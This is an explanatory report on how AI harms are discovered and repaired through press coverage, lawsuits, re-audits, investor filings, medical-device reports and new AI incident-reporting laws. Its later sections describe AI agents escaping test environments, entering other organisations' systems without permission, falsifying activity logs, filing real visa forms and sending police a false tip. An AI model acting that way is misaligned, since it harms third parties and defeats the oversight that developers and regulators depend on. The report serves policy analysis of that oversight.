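The press, the regulator and the school district all contributed here, and crediting only one of them would be arbitrary. The district's role is the least common. Its buses had cameras that recorded every vehicle passing illegally, so it could tell within days that an update had not solved the problem. Reporters seldom have such records, and they return to a story months later, if at all.

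Waymo's engineers appear to have been trying to correct the cause, unlike someone adding words to a blocked list, but a root-cause fix can also fail. To drive correctly around a school bus, a car must recognise the bus, its lights and its extended stop sign from many angles and in all weathers. An update can improve the car's driving in most of these conditions and miss some.

### Facebook's housing adverts

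The oldest case in the table best illustrates a promise that did not last. In 2016, ProPublica bought a housing advert on Facebook and excluded people whom Facebook had labelled as having an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although US law forbids housing adverts that discriminate by race. Angwin and Parris published the result on 28 October that year, in *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*.

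Two weeks later Facebook said it would stop advertisers from using these labels for housing, jobs and credit, and in February 2017 it announced a system to detect and reject discriminatory adverts. In November 2017 ProPublica repeated the test by buying dozens of rental adverts that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Angwin, Tobin and Varner reported in *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* that Facebook approved every one, nearly all within minutes. The company apologised and called the approvals a failure of enforcement.

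The February system had to identify an advert as housing before it could apply the rule, and it evidently missed these. Facebook had kept the exclusion tool and added a filter in front of it, which is cheaper than removing the tool but much easier to get wrong.

A more thorough change came in March 2019, nearly two and a half years after the first article, when Facebook settled lawsuits by civil rights groups. It agreed to stop letting advertisers for housing, jobs and credit target by age, gender or postcode. Press exposure mattered because ProPublica's work supplied much of the evidence, but the lawsuits produced the binding promise.

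Even that fix was incomplete. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook's own software could deliver housing and job adverts to racially skewed audiences even when the advertiser had excluded nobody, because it showed adverts to the people it predicted would respond. Meta agreed to address this in a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Each round of fixes had dealt with the mechanism that somebody had demonstrated, but left the underlying one in place.

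### The Gender Shades re-audit

The best evidence that publicity can lead to a lasting technical improvement comes from research on face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, classified faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were far worse at classifying women with darker skin than men with lighter skin. The researchers sent each company its results before publishing and then named the companies publicly, much as a security researcher would.

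Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for women with darker skin:

| Product | Named in 2018 study? | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
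| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions. Two cut their errors by roughly 90%, and IBM cut its by half. The two unnamed companies made about as many errors in 2018 as the named ones had made a year earlier. On its face, this suggests that being named made companies improve and that their competitors didn't learn much from watching.

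The comparison is incomplete because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved a great deal from an even worse start. The sample of five companies is also small, and the named ones may have had better engineers or have planned new versions anyway. Still, Microsoft and Megvii changed so much in so short a time that it is hard to believe the study had no effect.

The improvements may also not extend beyond the test. The companies knew which test the researchers would use and could in principle have tuned their products to do well on similar photographs. Microsoft said that it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, which would be a root-cause fix, but high accuracy on portraits of politicians doesn't guarantee the same results on blurred security footage. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's gender.

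The re-audit can't separate the effect of private notice from that of publication, since the companies got both. But it suggests that this remedy did better than the one at Facebook because the researchers gave the companies a number and a repeatable way of measuring it. An engineering team can spend six months working on a figure like "twenty-one per cent of these women", and anyone else can then check whether they succeeded.

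### Containment and root causes

Speed is a poor guide to whether a company has fixed the cause. OpenAI removed the search feature in a day and Microsoft blocked Jones's prompts in two, but only OpenAI removed the fault, which it could do by undoing one recent product decision. Copilot Designer's pictures of half-dressed women came from what DALL·E had learned in training, and no company retrains and tests a large image model in two days. A very quick fix for something a model has always done almost certainly limits the problem without removing its cause.

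Containment is often the right first step. If the homework chatbot is giving a child dangerous advice, its maker should block the topic immediately rather than wait for a retrained model. But blocking becomes a problem when it also ends the publicity. Microsoft had less reason to press OpenAI for a better model once the prompt "pro choice" returned a refusal, and xAI had less reason to change its private chatbot once the pictures stopped appearing under people's posts on X.

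In most of the cases with more thorough repairs, some pressure continued after the first article, such as a lawsuit or a repeated test. The evidence for this pattern is thin and somewhat circular, since the cases with long records are the ones that somebody kept following. There is no known retest of Microsoft Designer's January 2024 filters, so it is unclear how well they worked or for how long.

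## Which harms each channel misses

In all ten cases compared above, somebody noticed the fault and told the company, a regulator or the press. Many other harms are never noticed, or nobody reports them. Reporters need a story that readers will care about, and people who file a formal report usually have to describe a single event. Each channel therefore tends to miss particular harms, and some harms reach neither.

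### What reporters choose to cover

News stories probably cover only a small part of all AI incidents, as the OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents*, and that part changes with reporters' interests. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the stories in its news-based monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme with a shrinking share may still be getting more stories. If newspapers run 50 privacy stories out of 500 one year and 80 out of 1,600 the next, privacy's share halves while the number of privacy stories rises by 60%. A falling share also doesn't mean that the harm has become rarer.

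Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) traced similar shifts in the AIID in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*. From 2015 to 2018, robots and self-driving cars were among the most reported subjects. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, and by 2019 reporters were paying more attention to algorithms with wide social effects, such as those used in predictive policing. In 2023 the focus moved to ChatGPT and other generative AI. Robots presumably continued to injure people after coverage fell. Chen and colleagues note that robot accidents affected relatively few people, but injured workers still need the maker to fix the robot. Some changes in the archive are unrelated to journalism, such as the drop in reports in 2022, which was due to limits on the archive's own data collection.

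Large American companies dominate the record. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for the companies behind 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026. They matched 307 incidents to companies listed in the United States, and set aside only 26 because the company was listed abroad. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307. These companies may well cause more harm than others because they have so many users, so the counts can't show how much of the gap comes from reporters' preferences. But an archive that relies heavily on English-language news has probably missed many failures at, say, Indonesian lenders.

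Some stories don't identify a company. Misuse, such as deepfake fraud, made up 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues gathered from three databases. For 1,706 of the misuse incidents (45%), the records named no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system. A newspaper may describe how a caller used a cloned voice to rob a pensioner, but if nobody knows whose software cloned the voice, the article puts no pressure on the software's maker.

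Coverage also depends on who is hurt. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 US incidents affecting workers in the OECD's monitor between January 2023 and August 2024, with 6,744 news reports. They tended to be concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. Actors are also well known and used to talking to reporters. In that sector, 70% of the entries about workers concerned possible future harm. The monitor showed little or no harm to workers in construction or food, which may mean that AI had done little harm there or that reporters had not looked into it.

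Harm to workers is also hard to find in an archive. Ledford searched 721 AIID incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results, and classed 57 incidents as harm to workers. A search for "scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned 33, of which 11 were relevant. Workers were only in the background of many of the stories, so an official who relied on keywords would get a poor idea of how AI affects workers.

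### What advertisers can change

Newspapers may also know about a fault and not report it. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2017) compared nine carmakers' advertising in 115 American newspapers with the newspapers' coverage of those carmakers' recalls from 2000 to 2014. Recalls suit this test because car owners want to read about them but carmakers would prefer less coverage.

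Overall, newspapers wrote more about the recalls of carmakers that advertised more, probably because carmakers advertise where many people already drive their cars, and those people want news of recalls. To account for this, Beattie and colleagues compared each newspaper with itself over time, to see whether it wrote less about a carmaker after that carmaker had spent more than usual on advertising.

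Newspapers were slightly less likely to cover a carmaker's recalls if it had advertised more with them. In a given month, a newspaper had about a 7% chance of writing about a particular carmaker's recalls. Doubling the carmaker's advertising in that newspaper over the previous two years cut the chance by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, or 3 to 10% of its original value. At those rates, about eight of the 115 newspapers would cover a carmaker's recalls in an average month, and doubling its advertising in all of them would reduce that number by less than one. Advertising is therefore unlikely to keep a big recall out of the news, but it may matter more for a fault that only one local paper would have pursued.

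The effect was stronger for recalls that involved many vehicles or dangerous parts such as brakes and airbags, the recalls drivers most need to know about. It was also stronger where newspapers had few local competitors and where they were losing advertising to websites. Beattie and colleagues found suggestive evidence that when a carmaker had advertised more before a recall, its vehicles were involved in more fatal accidents in the month after it. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies' advertising has similar effects.

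### What companies tell investors

Formal records have different gaps. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyses more than 30,000 annual filings and finds that the share of listed American companies mentioning AI risk to investors rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though often in generic terms.

In half of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. This share was 41% when the harm fell on individuals or organisations, 53% when it fell on groups of people and 78% when it fell on society as a whole. Overall, the share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for damage to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power, it was still 96% for incidents since 2024.

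Even these figures overstate how much companies disclose. The homework chatbot's maker could get credit for disclosing the dieting advice without ever mentioning it, if it had warned investors that its AI might give harmful answers. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. When a company had disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases. The disclosures also don't seem to have led to repairs. Allmendinger and colleagues give examples of companies that did act, such as the driverless car company Cruise, which recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, but they attribute these changes to regulators, courts or the press.

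Chincholikar and Chawla used a stricter test. They checked whether companies identified each of the study's 307 incidents in reports filed over the following 12 months. Companies identified only four (1.3%). In three more cases, the company disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident behind it. Extending the search to 24 months added none.

Companies mostly disclosed incidents that had cost them money or led to formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported losses of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. The severity of the harm to other people made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed an incident. They disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents and five of the other 265, but seven disclosures are too few for a firm comparison.

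Neither study shows that a company broke the law, because an injury that is devastating for the victim can be financially trivial for a company the size of Alphabet. Both studies started from publicised incidents, so they can't show how often companies tell investors about harms the press missed.

### Reports about AI medical devices

Makers of medical devices have a more specific duty to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 devices that use AI, an average of just over one per device.

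Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of these reports (63%). Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product groups produced 82%. A device may have many reports because its maker is unusually diligent about reporting, not because the device is dangerous, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people use each device.

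The forms often lacked basic facts. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, 30% omitted the reporter's occupation, and about a third had no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. The categories could also be misleading. Makers filed two reports as deaths without blaming the device in either. They filed two others only as malfunctions, although in both a heart monitoring system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

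Better forms would still miss errors that appear only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. If the device were accurate, about 80 would have it. But none of the 70 healthy patients has an obvious malfunction to report, because the device gave each of them a 20% chance of being healthy. The error becomes clear only when somebody compares the predictions with the results for all 100. A doctor who finds a tool useless may also ignore it without telling the maker.

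Companies fix some devices without any visible report. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in the FDA's database and no matching safety notice from regulators in 18 European countries. Perhaps the makers found these faults in their own tests, or the reports used different names for the devices. A researcher who started from complaints or news stories could easily miss such recalls.

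Reports seem to indicate real problems with a device. Of the devices that had a report or a safety notice, 27% were later recalled, compared with 2.7% of the rest. Part of this difference is circular, because manufacturers use safety notices to announce corrective action, which can include the recall itself.

### What companies fail to notice

Companies can catch some faults before anyone complains. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as people use it, and slower checks that review stored records later. But in the cloud-service research cited in their paper, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitors can easily detect that a server has stopped responding but have more trouble detecting bad advice, so people may well report a larger share of harms like the one to the boy. The 38.3% figure leaves out incidents that neither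 people nor monitors detected.

A company can make its monitors more sensitive, but its staff will then have more alerts to check. Suppose a monitor scans a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Staff receive about 1,090 alerts a day, and only about one in twelve is real. If they tire of false alarms and close alerts too quickly, they will miss harms that the monitor flagged.

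Companies sometimes don't know what their own records contain. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Publicity about one company's failure apparently led others to look for their own, which a confidential report to OpenAI would not have done. But the publicity came only after the OpenAI incident, and both the press and the companies' own checks had missed the earlier ones.

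Mills (2026), in *Scoop* for Axios, reported that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In July, the AIID's entire archive held 1,597 incidents. The two numbers measure different things. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the companies' cases as episodes of unexpected model behavior, and many of these may have hurt nobody. Still, many possible near misses had stayed inside the companies, where reporters could learn of them only from a leak or an announcement.

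### Four kinds of harm

The table gives a rough judgement of what each route is likely to catch.

| Kind of harm | Example | Press | Formal channels | What both are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and visible | A driverless car hits a cyclist | Good, especially if the injury is serious | Good where the law requires a report | Minor crashes in places with few reporters and no duty to report |
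| Slow and statistical | A hiring program favours younger applicants | Poor, unless reporters test the system or obtain its data | Poor for single complaints, better for audits | Small differences in systems that nobody tests |
| Private | A chatbot gives a child dangerous dieting advice | Poor, unless the family speaks out or sues | Fair, if someone complains or a monitor flags it | Harm that the victim doesn't recognise or is ashamed to report |
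| Inside a company | An AI agent breaks out of a test environment | Poor, unless somebody leaks it | Fair, if staff can report it safely | Incidents that staff never look for, or that fall below narrow legal thresholds |

Statistical harms are especially hard to catch because the victims seldom know they were harmed. Suppose a hiring program selects 10% of younger applicants for interview and 8% of equally qualified older ones. A rejected 58-year-old can't tell whether her age mattered, because the program rejects at least 90% of both groups. An investigator would need about 3,200 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The employer may already have those records, but a newspaper or complaints office would have to collect them. ProPublica and the Gender Shades researchers avoided this problem by running their own tests.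 Outsiders can do that with an advertising tool or a face-analysis product, but sending an employer thousands of convincing job applications would be much harder.

Private harms are better reported through a confidential channel than to a newspaper. A woman whose colleague has used a chatbot to make a sexual image of her may want the company to stop it without anyone else knowing about the image. But a confidential channel works only if somebody uses it, and the boy with the homework chatbot may think he is getting good advice. If his mother hadn't read the conversations, the company would have had to rely on its monitors to find the problem.

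Those monitors don't exist for many models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer never sees the conversations. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting for such models and for AI agents. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They also note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. If one of these tools causes harm on somebody's laptop, the laptop's owner may be the only person able to report it, and may not know whom to tell.

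## How the AI reporting laws of 2025 and 2026 met their first tests

When an AI agent breaks out of a test, the company running the test holds most of the evidence, so a legal duty to report should be especially useful. Several laws now impose this duty on the developers of the most powerful models. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside systems they were not supposed to access, and lawyers still disagree about whether the companies had to report any of these incidents.

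### Who has to report what

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, less for the worst cases | Probably has little practical effect yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
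| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | The state | 72 hours | Starts in early 2027 |

In EU law, "high-risk" systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Models with "systemic risk" are the most powerful general-purpose ones. Both EU reporting duties use the same definition of a serious incident. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it is an AI system failure that directly or indirectly kills someone or seriously harms their health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment.

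Near misses are not on that list. However, OpenAI and other developers have signed a Code of Practice on complying with the Act. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) points out that the code requires them to consider near misses when they reassess their own risks. They therefore have to track near misses, but don't have to report them.

Of the reporting duties, the one for high-risk systems most directly connects a report with a repair. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report but must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It is doubtful whether this duty binds anyone yet. The European Commission said in 2025 that it would apply from August 2026, but later proposed postponing the main high-risk rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first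 requests for information*, Mätzler does not mention the high-risk rules among the changes that took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office did gain the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models that day.

*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California Assembly, 2026), a paper prepared for a legislative hearing, describes SB 53 as covering developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Their reports can be very short. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists their contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. According to Sidley, members of the public can report incidents too. Illinois has passed a law much like New York's. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that it also starts in early 2027 and that both states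 use essentially the Californian definition.

The EU's penalties can be much larger than California's. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. A manager would have to take that seriously but could treat the Californian penalty as a minor expense.

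These laws would probably not require anyone to report the homework chatbot's dieting advice unless the boy became seriously ill. Even then, only the EU's definition would clearly cover the case.

No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California's emergency office will start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received, if any, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Legislators don't seem to know either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

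### How the Hugging Face incident became known

Hugging Face runs a large public platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside an internal security test got into part of its systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

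By the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, the victim had already published an account of the attack, and OpenAI could no longer expect the matter to stay private. OpenAI might still have disclosed it without that prompting.

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, but outsiders had trouble establishing which incident it had reported. In early September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, which Hennis understood to be about a German website that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* then reported that OpenAI had notified the office about Hugging Face but not about the website. Euractiv's version is more credible because it had answers from a Commission spokesperson, but outsiders cannot check the report itself.

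In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the agents had communicated with one another, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report, published late that month, gave the public its fullest independent account, but OpenAI had limited what they could examine. Their investigation covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the two organisations also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated and remedied the failure.

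Because of this last restriction, the investigators could explain much of what the agents did but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the root cause. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have had to accept such terms.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and other developers looked for similar incidents of their own. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

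### Whether OpenAI had to report it

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, said that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident injured nobody, and the known financial harm was limited.

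The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena break it down into three conditions, all of which the incident has to meet:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour;
- the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to complete their task. The METR report later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. Snow gave his view before that report came out. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met the condition about tests, because OpenAI had been measuring the models' security skills and was not trying to provoke deception or a real attack.

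The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet. An agent breaking into a company without permission is alarming, but much less serious than killing 50 people. Snow may well be right on this ground, although the answer also depends on facts that only OpenAI had. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must work out whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous it was before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help officials find that out.

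The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair reading of a law about catastrophes, and an office that received reports of every minor breach might miss the important ones. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, was running for Congress on his AI record when he said he believed his earlier, stricter bill would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

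Even if the incident had qualified, a report to California would have added little. If OpenAI understood on 14 July what its agents had done, it would have had until 29 July to report, eight days after it told the public. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it been in force, would have fallen on 17 July, so an official there would have learned of OpenAI's role four days before the public. But the official would have received only a brief summary, which the public would have had no right to see.

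The legal position in Europe is also uncertain. The incident caused no deaths, and a break-in at a platform for sharing models isn't obviously serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents but aren't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

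Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act, which mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, covers models that escape from a test environment. One of the two OpenAI models involved was public, and the other was unreleased. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would presumably have had a stronger argument for not reporting.

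The AI Office followed up despite uncertainty about the law. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, the office judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so a company might challenge a fine. Still, the AI Office can demand a better answer if a company's first one is inadequate, while a reporter can only publish that it was.

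### Incidents that nobody reported

The table compares how the public learned of six incidents. The last column covers only what is publicly known, so a company may have made other reports in confidence.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | Known notice to a government |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | The EU's AI Office |
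| Claude models in three organisations' systems | Anthropic on 30 July | None known |
| OpenAI agents on a German website | Reuters in early September | No report to the AI Office by mid-September |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a software registry | Outside researchers on 11 September | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | Google, after a question from the *Wall Street Journal* | None known |
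| Visa applications filed by an Anthropic model | Axios and Anthropic on 9 October | The State Department on 8 October |

None of these incidents first became public because a law required it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reaches the same conclusion about recent incidents generally. The comparison is a little unfair to formal reporting, because these laws mostly require reports to governments, and the table leaves out any incident that a company reported and fixed without publicity.

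The two incidents from May are more serious evidence against the current laws. According to Hennis, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the German website for weeks before saying anything publicly. OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems account. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing to report. An investigator with access to the logs could probably settle this, but so far there are only competing accounts.

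OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face but not about the other two incidents. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets "serious incident" narrowly, since Hugging Face seems to have been the worst of the three. The public also learned of Hugging Face first, so OpenAI may have reported it because it could no longer conceal the incident. The narrow interpretation explains slightly more, because OpenAI still had not filed a formal report on RubyGems a week after the researchers published their account.

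Google had gone nearly two months without disclosing the Gemini incident when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Fischer and Presta. The incident happened during a test that an outside laboratory ran, so at least two organisations could have told the public earlier. This is a fairly clear case of a journalist's question prompting disclosure, though Google may have been preparing an announcement anyway.

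A company can also notify a government badly. After one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A law that allowed an incomplete first report and named a recipient would have dealt with both the delay and the choice of inbox.

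### Twenty visa applications

In October, Anthropic reported an incident that had attracted no known press attention. A model it was testing had filled in the public form for non-immigrant visas on the US State Department's website, once in May and 19 times in August. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), the applications were incomplete and the model filed them after practice environments failed to load.

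Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. The department said that it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Axios reported these details on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic's own report, published late the same day, confirmed the Philadelphia incident but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

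This is close to what supporters of formal reporting want. The company found a fault that had caused little harm, told the affected department and said the activity had stopped. Its staff might never have guessed that an AI model had filled in 20 poor applications, so a private notice was probably the only practical way for them to find out.

No law seems to have required the notice. The applications hurt nobody, so they would not meet California's definition unless the model had also deceived Anthropic in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Merken and Scarcella (2026) had explained in a September Reuters article, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that there was no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, and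 state laws cover leaks of personal data. The twenty bad visa applications would be unlikely to fall under either rule.

Anthropic's decision was therefore voluntary, but it came after three months of stories about escaped agents. Leading developers had also recently signed an accord with the White House committing them to controls and audits. In a calmer year, Anthropic or another company might have kept quiet. The notice also wasn't especially quick. The State Department learned of the first application about five months after the model filed it, and one or two weeks after Anthropic discovered the problem.

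### The White House demand

The government replied through the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had created on 4 October, according to Cross. It said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". It told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected bodies and the public, and to help anyone the incidents had harmed.

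Until then, the administration had relied on voluntary arrangements. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. It also didn't set a deadline in days or define an incident, so a company can't tell whether it has to report a model that fills in one web form by mistake. The incident categories NIST had proposed in May are more precise, but they don't oblige companies to report anything.

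The demand may still affect companies' behaviour. One of the task force's co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the FTC, which Merken and Scarcella say could act against a company that conceals known dangers or misrepresents its safeguards. A company that signed the accord and then hid an incident would also risk the government making business harder for it in other ways. This threat is real but unpredictable, because it depends on who holds office and what they decide to do.

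In November, the task force added an incentive to the demand by urging federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This offers companies much less protection than pilots get when they report to NASA, because pilots know in advance the conditions for avoiding a penalty. An AI company knows only that the White House has encouraged agencies to be lenient, and this encouragement wouldn't bind a state attorney general or a private claimant.

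Pilots also report to a body that is separate from the regulator. The federal AI safety centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, might have played a similar role because it is an independent division of the Commerce Department. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Companies may be less frank with a body that answers to politicians, particularly if they have quarrelled with the administration.

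California may eventually accept a federal report in place of a state one. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, allows the state's emergency office to recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict. The October statement would probably not qualify because it contains so little detail.

### What prompted the changes

Most of the changes after July concerned how companies report incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected model behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. This was less than two weeks after Reuters' story about the German website and five days after the RubyGems researchers published their findings. The Commission had also warned developers at the start of the month to take incident reporting seriously. These three events were too close together to credit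 only one, but the Reuters story and the RubyGems findings probably mattered most because they publicly exposed incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed.

In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over the incidents and notes that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. California's officials had already concluded that the existing law didn't cover the Hugging Face incident, so they can hardly have been responding to a report filed under it, and they learned of the incident the same way everyone else did.

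The press played a smaller part in this than the amount of coverage might suggest. Journalists exposed the German website and got Google to speak about Gemini. But Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems, security researchers found the RubyGems activity, and Anthropic discovered its incidents by checking its records. Coverage then brought these discoveries to legislators' attention and made it harder for companies to say nothing.

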